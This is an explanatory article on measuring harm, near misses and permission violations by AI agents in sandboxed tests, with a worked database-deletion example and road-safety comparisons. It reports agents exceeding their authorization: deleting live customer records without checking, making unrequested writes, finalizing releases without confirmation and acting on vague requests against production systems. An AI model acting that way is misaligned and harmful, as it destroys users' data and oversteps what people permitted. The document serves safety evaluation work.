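# Harm and near-miss metrics for AI agents in sandboxed environments

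## What counts as harm, a near miss and an incident when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reacts to the results. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, manage calendars and edit databases. A wrong action can wipe files or pay the wrong person, so developers often test an agent first in a sandbox, an environment where its actions have no effect on anything outside. Harm and near-miss metrics measure how often the agent did damage inside the sandbox and how often it came close.

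Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The tools are the important part when considering harm, because a model without them can only produce text. Each action taken through a tool, such as running a shell command, writing to a database or sending an email, is a tool call. Some tool calls only read information, while others change the state of the environment, meaning its contents at a given moment, such as files, database rows, permissions and sent messages.

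A run also leaves a trajectory, the ordered record of the instructions, the tool calls, the tools' outputs and the agent's own messages. The trajectory may not match the state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of a run that the flight is booked, when the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Four runs on a customer database

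Suppose a software firm keeps two databases with the same layout. The live database holds paying customers' accounts, and the other is a copy for testing, where staff have created 40 fake accounts numbered from 9000 up. An engineer asks an agent to remove the test accounts from the customer database, meaning those 40. In the live database, the numbers from 9000 up belong to 1,200 real customers. The agent connects to whichever database a settings file names, and an earlier job may have left that file pointing to the live one. A tester recreates this setup in a sandbox, with fictional customers in place of the real ones, and runs the agent many times.

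In the checked run, the agent first queries the database's name, sees that it is the test copy, and deletes the 40 rows. In the lucky run, it deletes the same 40 rows without checking, and the settings file happens to name the test copy. In the blocked run, the agent again skips the check, but the file names the live database. The command would delete 1,200 customer records, but the database rejects it because the agent's account has read-only access. The harmful run is the same except that the account can also write, so the records are deleted.

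| Run | Database and access | Change to the state | Task done? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Test copy, writable | 40 test accounts deleted | Yes | Safe success |
| Lucky | Test copy, writable | 40 test accounts deleted | Yes | Near miss |
| Blocked | Live database, read-only | None | No | Near miss, with an attempted permission violation |
| Harmful | Live database, writable | 1,200 customers deleted | No | Harm (an incident, if it happens outside testing) |

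Harm is damage to people, their property or their rights. Nobody loses anything in a sandbox, so harm there means a change that would be damage if the environment were real, and the tester has to specify those changes in advance. A hazard is a feature of the environment that can turn an ordinary action into harm, such as the settings file in the example. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds reported agent failures as offline tests, uses the word in much the same way. One of its hazards, taken from the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent, is a test suite that shares its database with the live site. An agent that runs the tests after fixing a bug, as a programmer would, deletes the live rows.

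(The word has a second use that invites confusion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report. That takes in the settings file and the blocked deletion alike. Here a hazard is only ever a feature of the environment.)

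### Harm, side effects and permission violations

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. Many are trivial, such as draft or test files that nobody requested, which are untidy but seldom cause worse problems. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a 2026 benchmark of coding agents, found that agents created such files in up to 10.33% of cases on its coding tasks.

A permission violation is a tool call that makes or attempts a change outside the authorization set, the list of changes that the user's request permits. For the database task, that list contains only the 40 deletions in the test copy. A tool call can be a violation even if the software allows it, as in the harmful run, where the database allowed the agent to delete customer records that the engineer's request did not cover.

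Researchers disagree about whether every permission violation counts as harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a study of what agents do after an error interrupts them halfway through a task, defines an action as harmful if it causes a state change that the task statement does not allow. A reader can apply this definition without ranking consequences, but the study's raters agreed about the harmful action in only 169 of 200 episodes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, counts successful writes outside an authorization set. It describes this count as a measure of noncompliance, "not realized harm", because the scoring code does not assess how bad the consequences are.

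The second position seems better, because an agent can exceed its permission without causing harm, or cause harm while staying within it. An agent that adds an unrequested comment to an internal ticket has exceeded its permission and probably hurt nobody. An agent that orders exactly the dish its user named, for a guest whose nut allergy is listed on another page, has followed the request exactly and may put someone in hospital. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary applications, consists of cases roughly like the second, where the danger is apparent only when two innocuous facts are combined. An authorization set based on the wording of the request would miss these cases.

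### Why task success hides a near miss

Failing a task is also different from causing harm. An agent that replies that it cannot find the database has failed without harming anyone. Another might delete the 40 test accounts as asked but also delete the firm's only backup while tidying up, completing the task and causing serious harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) measures this combination in coding agents given instructions that ask for nothing harmful. In the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also contained an unauthorized write. Ambiguous requests, such as forwarding a colleague's email when two messages fit the description, raise that figure because the benchmark sets no goal for them and so counts the goal as met. On the unambiguous tasks the share was 4.1%, and a success score would not reveal those writes either.

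In those cases, someone who looks can at least find the damage or the extra write. The lucky run is harder to detect because it leaves the database in the same state as the checked run, so any score that depends only on the final state must rate the two runs the same. Much testing works this way. In τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, the score depends on the final database and what the agent finally tells the customer, but not on whether the agent followed the required steps, as the tests in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) show.

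*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counts lucky runs on the airline tasks from the same family. In one case, a customer wants to cancel a reservation and mentions having made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without opening the reservation, but the customer was telling the truth, so the database ends up correct. For each tool call that changes the state, the method searches the trajectory for an earlier read that would have supplied the facts the policy depends on. If there is none, the call is a near miss. Across six models, with 50 tasks and four attempts at each, between 8% and 17% of the runs that changed the state reached the correct final state with such a check missing.

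Their near miss is narrower than the one in the table. It concerns company policy, where the damage may be no more than an undeserved refund, and it applies only to runs that end correctly, so it excludes the blocked run. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which adapts the measure to single tool calls, explicitly leaves out blocked attempts, and the scoring code in *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores calls that fail. That is reasonable if the aim is to find what a success score misses or to record what changed, but it is a poor choice for anyone worried about damage. An agent could repeatedly send forbidden deletions to a database that refuses them and have no near misses recorded, even though only a permission setting prevented the deletions, and the next customer may configure that setting differently.

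A near miss here is a run that caused no harm but would have if some condition outside the agent's control had been different. The lucky run would have lost the customer data if the settings file had been different, and the blocked run would have done so if the account's access had been different. In the checked run, a different settings file would have made the query return the wrong name, and a sensible agent would then have stopped. However, almost any run would have caused harm under some imaginable condition. Even the checked run would have ended badly if the database had returned a false name. The tester therefore has to name the hazard, and with it the condition to vary, before the definition is usable.

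### When harm becomes an incident

From here on, an incident means an event that happens outside testing, or escapes from it, in which an agent's action causes real harm. The deletion in the harmful run would be an incident if it happened at the firm itself, but not while the run stays in the sandbox.

Official and scholarly definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, as does the European Union's AI Act for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm" events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, as the industrial safety literature does.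 A blocked deletion at a real company could therefore be counted as an incident under one definition and not another. Sidhu and colleagues list the border between incident and near miss as an open question. Requiring actual harm is more convenient for comparing tests with reality, because it keeps the harm to be predicted separate from the near misses that might predict it.

### Innocent tasks and requested harm

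In all four runs the engineer wanted something harmless. Much of the work on agent safety concerns misuse, in which a user asks the agent to do damage, or prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. *SEAM* separates both from harm under benign instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harms by the intent of whoever operates the agent, so prompt injection counts as unintentional. For measurement it matters more whether anyone, including an attacker, asked for the damage. A refusal is the right result when a user asks for damage, because completing the task is the harm. When nobody has asked for damage, a refusal is just a failure to do the job, and the tester wants to know whether the agent can do the job without breaking anything.

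The main concern here is harm that nobody requested, which appears to make up most of the public record. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard. The proportion is a rough guide because such collections rely on news stories and company statements, which may report spectacular blunders more often than quiet thefts.

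### Why testers count near misses

Serious harm is rare in any single run. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. About nine in ten led only to wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved agents exceeding explicit limits on their authority, for instance by finalizing a release without confirmation. The count of eleven is uncertain, because the episodes include only what developers complained about in the chat, and the language model that graded severity matched the human experts on 64% of a checked sample. But the number would still be small if it were several times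 larger.

If the true rate of serious harm is eleven in 20,574 sessions, or roughly one in 1,900, a tester who runs an agent 200 times has about a 90% chance of seeing none. For an agent twice as dangerous, the chance is still about 81%, so a clean record in 200 runs is very weak evidence of which of the two agents the tester has. Near misses would distinguish the agents better if they occurred at rates similar to those in the airline tests. An agent that skips the check in 8% of runs would produce about 16 near misses in 200, and one that skips it in 16% would produce about 32, a difference that a tester has a fair chance of noticing.

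Other industries record near misses for the same reason. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm.

Near misses are not informative just because they are plentiful. An agent might skip checks mostly when little is at stake but reliably make them before a large deletion, in which case a high near-miss rate would exaggerate the danger. An agent with the opposite habit would look safer than it is. A count of frequent harmless events used in place of a count of rare harmful ones is called a surrogate safety measure, and its usefulness depends on how closely the two are correlated. Road-safety researchers have worked on this problem the longest, using measures such as time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide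 if both kept their present speed and course.

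## How do near-miss measures work in road safety, and do they predict crashes?

Drivers in the United States had about 1.3 crashes per million kilometres in 2018 (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023, *PRISMA*). At that rate, engineers may need years of records to tell whether a new layout has made a junction safer. For more than fifty years, traffic researchers have worked on how to measure near misses instead and argued about what they predict.

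### How close two road users come

Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation*, trace time-to-collision to work by Hayward in 1971. When one vehicle follows another, the measure divides the gap between them by the speed at which it is closing:

time-to-collision = gap ÷ (speed of the vehicle behind − speed of the vehicle ahead)

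Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 20 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so time-to-collision is 2 seconds. If neither driver changes speed for a second, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and time-to-collision to 1 second. The car's driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard but within an ordinary car's ability. Time-to-collision falls to a minimum of about 0.75 seconds during the braking, and the car slows to the lorry's speed after 1.7 seconds, when the gap is 1.7 metres.

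Time-exposed time-to-collision is the total time that a driver's time-to-collision stays below a chosen threshold. With a common threshold of 1.5 seconds, the driver in the example spends about 2 seconds below it. This distinguishes a brief dip from a long period of driving too close. Both measures suit rear-end conflicts.

Required deceleration does too. It is the braking that the driver behind needs to avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, and it equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. In the example, it is 2.5 metres per second squared at 20 metres and 5 at 10 metres. If the driver had waited another half second, it would have reached 10, which is more than most cars can manage. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the figure means little until it is compared with the deceleration the car can achieve.

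For crossing paths, engineers mostly use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving the patch of road where the paths cross and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears the patch 0.8 seconds before a van enters it, the value is 0.8 seconds. Measuring it doesn't require guessing what either would have done next. However, engineers only know the value after the encounter, so it cannot trigger a warning (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*).

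Each measure misses some dangerous situations. Time-to-collision is infinite whenever the gap is not closing, so a car five metres behind a lorry at the same motorway speed registers no danger until the lorry brakes. The standard formula also ignores sideways movement. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated an articulated lorry cutting in front of a car. An existing two-dimensional version of the measure identified 7 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while a version that accounted for the trailer's angle identified 14.

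### Conflicts, pyramids and fixed ratios

Before cameras could track vehicles, trained observers stood at junctions and counted near misses, or "conflicts", by eye. This method is called the traffic conflict technique. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of a conflict, which dates from 1977, as a situation in which two or more road users come so close that they risk colliding if their movements don't change. In the technique's simplest form, engineers estimate the number of crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts.

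Near-miss measures are based on a pyramid that the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén set out in 1987. Ordinary encounters form the base, followed by slight conflicts, serious conflicts and crashes, with fatal crashes at the tip. The pyramid resembles an older triangle from factory safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in 1931 that of 330 similar accidents, 300 would injure nobody, 29 would cause minor injuries and one would cause a major injury. If such proportions were constant, researchers could calculate the size of the top layer from a count of the bottom one, and reducing the bottom layer would also reduce the top.

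They are not constant, and the clearest evidence comes from cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study equipped 100 vehicles around Washington, DC, this way and recorded about 2 million miles of everyday driving over a year. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared the study's 68 crashes with its 760 near-crashes. A near-crash was any situation in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

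Overall there were 11 near-crashes for each crash, but the ratio depended on the type of conflict. Conflicts with the vehicle ahead produced 377 near-crashes and 14 crashes, or 27 to one, while events involving a single vehicle produced 49 near-crashes and 24 crashes, or two to one. Preventing every conflict with the vehicle ahead would therefore have removed half of the near-crashes but only a fifth of the crashes. The ratio also varied with traffic density, road alignment and road surface condition.

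### Do near misses and crashes rise and fall together?

Crash and near-crash counts may rise and fall together even without a fixed ratio between them. In the 100-Car data, each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. Guo and colleagues also estimated how much various risk factors raised the odds of a crash, once from crashes alone and once with near-crashes added. Adding near-crashes made the estimates more precise but always lower, so Guo and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on the danger.

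A more troubling difference is that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues do not think this rules out near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes, because they do not regard the driver's reaction as a risk factor.

That reply seems hasty, because an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody reacts. If a driver looks at a phone for three seconds and the car ahead happens not to brake, the event is not counted. The same definition would leave out the lucky run on the customer database. The count therefore misses close calls in which nobody noticed the danger in time, even though some of the worst crashes involve people who were not paying attention.

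SHRP 2, the successor to the 100-Car study, covered 34.5 million miles and yielded about 7,000 verified near-crashes, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, rated 2,000 of these near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and normal driving. It concluded that near-crashes can inform models of moderate-severity and high-severity events, but that their validity for extreme crashes needs more work.

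In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison using a cruder near miss, hard braking. They compared hard-braking records from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes, covering about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. They divided both counts by the distance driven, which serves as the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. Otherwise, busy roads would look dangerous just because they carry more traffic.

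Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and number of lanes. At one freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. But the link was much stronger in Virginia, where the regression coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and just over 1% more in California. Applying Virginia's coefficient to California would therefore overstate the increase more than tenfold.

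The braking data also came from one recent month, while the crash data came from the previous decade. The comparison can therefore show that some roads are persistently worse than others, but not that a fall in hard braking this year will bring fewer crashes next year.

### Extrapolating from near misses to a crash

All of these comparisons need crash records. Extreme value theory offers a way to predict crashes without them. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record. Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions in 2006, and researchers have since tried it on rare failures of language models.

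The analyst first reverses the sign of time-to-collision so that the closest calls have the largest values: −2 seconds is mild, −0.5 is dangerous and 0 is a collision. The analyst then fits a curve to only the closest calls, because comfortable encounters provide little information about dangerous ones, and calculates what share of the curve lies beyond zero. That share is the estimated probability of a crash, even if the sample contains no crashes. Multiplying it by the number of events expected in a year gives an estimated yearly crash count.

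One way to select the closest calls is block maxima. The analyst divides the observations into blocks, such as hours or single overtaking manoeuvres, and keeps the worst value from each. If the blocks are large enough, these worst values approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here G(x) is the probability that the worst value in a block is no higher than x. The location μ sets the curve's position, the scale σ sets its spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0).

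The alternative, peaks over a threshold, keeps every value beyond a cut-off, such as every time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. An hour with three close calls then contributes all three. The analyst fits a different curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which the values pass the cut-off. The probability that such a conflict becomes a crash is

[1 + ξd/σ]^(−1/ξ)

where d is the distance from the cut-off to a collision, in this case 1.5 seconds. With a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.2, the answer is about 0.001. A junction with 10,000 such conflicts a year should then expect about ten crashes.

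### How well the extrapolation has worked

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) tested block maxima in a driving simulator. In a simulator, as in a sandbox, harm can be allowed to happen, so the prediction and the outcome come from the same runs. A hundred drivers completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres on two-lane roads and had nine head-on collisions. The researchers set the collisions aside and fitted the curve to the 463 manoeuvres that ended less than 1.5 seconds from the oncoming vehicle, adjusting for traffic, road curvature and the driver's gender.

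The model predicted a head-on collision in 1.95% of these close passes, and one occurred in 9 of 472 (1.91%). The match is this close partly by luck, because nine collisions are compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 3.1%. For rear-end collisions, the basic model predicted 0.33% and the observed rate was 0.40%, based on only two collisions. The researchers had also rescaled the rear-end data using a method they chose because it predicted better, so the collisions did have some influence on the model.

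The same method has failed badly on real roads. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, by Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, applied it to rear-end conflicts in the 100-Car data. The fitted curve had a location of −1.21 seconds, a scale of 0.21 and a shape of −0.096. These values give a crash probability of about 0.0002 per event, or less than a tenth of a crash over roughly 400 events. The drivers had 14 crashes, far above the paper's own 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.09.

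The explanation is that the usable near-crashes were unlike most of the crashes. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had radar signals clean enough to calculate time-to-collision, and all 29 happened at fairly high speed, whereas all but two of the crashes happened in stop-start traffic. The curve may have described fast near-crashes quite well, but it could not predict crashes that arose in another way.

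Jonasson and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons, with mixed results. In the first, Tarko used eight hours of observation at twelve junctions in Indiana to estimate four years of right-angle collisions. The estimate for one junction was 387, while the chart's scale for the others ends at 50. The second comparison used 117 trips by instrumented cars on a 2.3-mile stretch of road to predict 12 departures from the road a year. Crashes of that kind averaged 1.8 a year. A car can leave the road without crashing, so both figures may be right, but the comparison is not a strict test.

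Developers of automated cars are particularly interested in the method because confirming from crashes alone that such a car is safe could take decades. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used a field test of 250,000 kilometres and found the estimates "reasonable" compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. But a companion study, *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017), found that the choice of closeness measure significantly changed the conclusions.

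More recent work uses sensor data from automated vehicles in traffic. Salah and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Anis and others that used such data to estimate crash risk across six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a 2026 extension that added near misses with kerbs and barriers. These studies show that the calculation can be run on such data at scale. They would validate the method only if the estimated risks matched later crashes.

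### Safe endings, thresholds and tails

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, object that countless encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. They conclude that near-miss measures can rank situations by severity but cannot show how likely a crash is. Frequent safe endings do not by themselves make near-miss counts uninformative. In the junction example above, 999 conflicts in 1,000 end safely, and the count would still be informative if that share were the same everywhere. But the share varies, which can also make rankings wrong. In the 100-Car study, near-crashes with the vehicle ahead were over seven times as common as single-vehicle near-crashes, yet single-vehicle events caused more crashes.

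Researchers also disagree about where a near miss begins. Jiao and colleagues note that 3 seconds may be dangerous on a highway but harmless when two drivers cooperate in a lane change. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* adds that different definitions produce different numbers of near-crashes from the same recordings. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) responds that extreme value methods can derive the threshold from the data. That is less arbitrary than picking a round number, but a good fit to the near misses does not guarantee a good prediction of crashes. Jiao and colleagues prefer to drop the universal threshold and measure how unusual a given closeness is for that kind of encounter. They trained such a measure on German highway lane changes, and it gave effective warnings when they tested it on near-crashes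 from the 100-Car study.

The hardest objection to answer comes from Li, Cao and colleagues, who argue that extreme value theory depends on strong assumptions about the shape of the tail that are difficult to verify. In the junction example, changing the shape parameter from −0.2 to −0.1, with the scale held fixed, raises the prediction from about 10 crashes a year to about 90. A difference of 0.1 is only about two standard errors in the simulator study, which had 463 close passes. De Gelder and colleagues add that assuming a fixed distribution is justified only with a lot of data, and that the estimate doesn't account for later changes in how drivers behave.

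*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression on crash records. These results are a fair reason not to reject the method outright, but they don't help an analyst who is studying a new kind of vehicle and has no crashes to check predictions against, which is the case where the method would be most valuable.

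### Conditions for a valid surrogate

Tarko and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a surrogate needs an observable event other than a crash and a link between that event and crashes, as Porter, Kersavage and colleagues, in *Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data*, report. Guo and colleagues are more specific about the link. They require similar causes and a strong association between the two frequencies in different settings. Together with the failures above, these principles suggest five conditions that do not depend on vehicles:

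- The event has a definition that lets two people count the same number from the same record, and it is common enough to count. The count comes with its exposure.
- The event arises in the same way as the harm and differs from it only in some late circumstance, such as a quick reaction or luck. The definition does not leave out the cases in which nobody reacted.
- Its rate rises and falls with the rate of harm across the settings that someone wants to compare, including before and after a change meant to improve safety. If the ratio varies, the user at least knows in which direction the error runs.
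- For extrapolation, there is also a continuous scale of closeness on which harm sits at a known point, with enough observations near that point to fit the tail.
- Somebody has checked the predictions against harms that played no part in building the measure, under conditions like those in which people will rely on it.

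## How are permission violations and risky tool calls counted?

Permission violations are easier to count consistently than most signs of unsafe behaviour, because a program can compare the changes an agent made with the changes the user permitted. It is harder to decide what the user permitted and how much danger a violation indicates.

### Subtracting the authorization set

SABench, the benchmark of office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, makes this comparison. Each task comes with a starting state, an authorization set and the conditions for success. The scoring program then works in four steps:

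1. It goes through the trajectory and extracts every successful write, meaning every tool call that changed the state. It ignores reads, failed calls and calls that left everything as it was.
2. It converts each write to a standard form: the tool, the action, the object, the fields changed, and whether the change reaches anyone outside the workspace.
3. It replays the writes in order on a copy of the starting state and checks whether the result meets the conditions for success.
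4. It subtracts the authorized writes from the writes that happened.

The paper calls the remainder collateral damage:

collateral damage = W ∖ (E ∪ I)

W is the set of successful writes, E is the authorization set, and the backslash means "with these removed". I is a bookkeeping allowance with only one entry, which lets the agent mark an email as read if it also replied to, forwarded or otherwise dealt with it.

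In one task, the agent has to answer a client's complaint about a software timeout. The complaint also has an open ticket in the support system. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket. The replay shows that the task succeeded, and the comment remains after the subtraction.

In the customer-database example, E contains the 40 deletions in the test copy. The harmful run deletes 1,200 accounts in the live database. None of those deletions is in E, so all 1,200 remain. Nothing remains in the checked and lucky runs, where W equals E, or in the blocked run, where the only deletion failed. The standard form has to name the database as well as the account. If it recorded only "account 9001", up to 40 of the live deletions would match entries in E and be counted as authorized.

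### What SABench found

The benchmark has 201 tasks, and each of the eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports at least one unauthorized write in 15.2% of all runs, compared with the 12.8% noted earlier for runs that met the user's goal. The rate was about 22% when the object belonged to a series or thread, such as a recurring meeting, and 9.4% when it stood alone.

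Rates of unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models met the goal about equally often (85.6% and 90.5%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both succeeded about 88% of the time, but their rates of unauthorized writes were 7.5% and 23.9%.

Despite its name, the "collateral damage" metric counts runs with a violation, whether or not the violation caused harm. A run counts once whether it contains one stray comment or 1,200 deletions. In half of the violating runs, someone outside the workspace could see an unauthorized write, such as an email to the wrong customer. That is closer to harm, but the label only describes who could see the change, so an email containing a trade secret would get the same label as a harmless one.

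### Rules about order

Subtraction cannot separate the lucky run from the checked run, because both made the same writes. A rule about the order of tool calls can. Researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and a program then tests them against the trajectory. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give this example:

G(search → F cite)

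G means "at every step" and F means "at some later step", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. "Confirm before changing" needs a third operator, P, for "at some earlier step". The rule for the database is then G(delete → P check), meaning that every deletion must come after a check. The lucky and harmful runs break this rule, and so does the blocked run if the trajectory includes failed calls. Rabinovich and colleagues use much the same idea to count missing checks on the airline tasks.

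A rule that only requires a check before a deletion is too easy to satisfy. An agent could check one database and then delete from another, so the rule has to tie the two calls to the same object. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, a rule requires the agent to open a file before reading it, and both calls must name the same file. An agent could also learn from the check that it has the live database and delete anyway, so the rule must also take the result of the check into account. *LEANGUARD* (2026) similarly requires that a customer has confirmed the exact exchange a shop's customer-service agent is about to make.

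Elkoussy and Perez combine many weighted rules into one score, which is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. This suits training, where partial credit helps, but it is risky as a safety metric. With 20 equally weighted rules, an agent that skips only the required check before deletion still scores 0.95.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures with up to 50 required tool calls, and every model did worst on overall order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. The tools did integer arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so these figures may not apply to agents that delete records. The method also depends on experts to write the rules, and they point out that an agent that follows a harmful procedure perfectly still causes harm.

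### Lists and risk tiers

A simpler approach is to list dangerous commands and count how often the agent uses them. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that uses 170 rules to check each tool call before it runs. The program assigns the call one of five risk levels (none, low, medium, high or critical) and decides whether to allow it, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. On 300 test scenarios, the program's decision matched the expected one 95.0% of the time, but its risk level matched only 73.7% of the time. Counting the calls it decides to block is therefore more reliable than counting the calls it rates "critical".

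Assigning the wrong level matters more when a score uses levels as weights. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) weights each mistake 1, 2 or 4 according to how hard the action is to undo, so moving a mistake by one level doubles or halves its weight.

The text of a command doesn't determine how dangerous it is. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database reset, which is routine in development and catastrophic in production. Its benchmark of coding agents therefore combines lists of harmful commands for each task with general rules about the state of the environment, such as a ban on destructive file changes. A language model also reads each run and can add violations, but it cannot remove any that the rules found.

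In 241 of the 716 tasks, the request looks reasonable, and only something in the workspace, such as a note in a README file, shows that carrying it out would be unsafe. Across 13 models, the violation rate on those tasks was 82.5%. The rate was 68.3% on tasks where the workspace contained no warning or attacker's instruction, but the agent could choose between a safe and a risky method. Hu and colleagues built every task around a danger, so neither figure is an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

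Permission, like the state, can change whether an action is judged safe. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. They judged that 124 could be safe if the user had explicitly authorized a limited use, but dangerous if the user's intention was unclear.

The measures give quite different results on the four database runs:

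| Run | Unauthorized writes | Rule: check before deleting | List: any deletion of accounts | List: deletion aimed at live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 0 | Kept | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Lucky | 0 | Broken | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Blocked | 0 | Broken | Flagged | Flagged |
| Harmful | 1,200 | Broken | Flagged | Flagged |

Only the rule about order separates the safe run from both near misses, but it can't tell the near misses apart from the harm. A tester who wants both distinctions has to report the results of both the rule and the subtraction.

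### When one count mixes attempts and effects

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) combine several of these measures in a single count in *AGENTS4D*. They tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on 328 cases, for 6,560 runs. Of these, 4,461 (68.0%) triggered an unsafe signal, and 4,344 of those still completed the task.

An unsafe signal is a condition that the researchers fixed in advance for each case. It may concern the agent's messages, tool calls, files, the state of the workspace or the records of a simulated service. In cases about leaking data, the signal is usually a planted secret that appears in a document or an outgoing message. In cases about unauthorized access, a specified attempt counts as a signal even if the environment blocks it. The total of 4,461 therefore includes both attempts and effects and is not a count of harmful runs.

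Every case contains material designed to mislead the agent, such as a memo that falsely claims to come from the personnel department, so 68% is not a rate for everyday use either. The completion figure also needs care because some of the checks are lenient. In nine cases, the agent has to compile a staff manual, and any nonempty document in the right place counts as complete.

### Who sets the boundary when a request is vague?

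All these counts depend on someone's decision about what the request allowed. In 45 of the SABench tasks, the request fits more than one object, and the benchmark leaves the authorization set empty, so any write before a clarifying question counts as a violation. The models were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they wrote without asking in 38.8% of these runs. On the other tasks, 8.4% of runs contained an unauthorized write.

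For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, without changing the correct target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the request named the target precisely, compared with 75.1% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often when the wording placed the operation on a shared production system (64.0%) as when it placed it on a contained one (65.5%).

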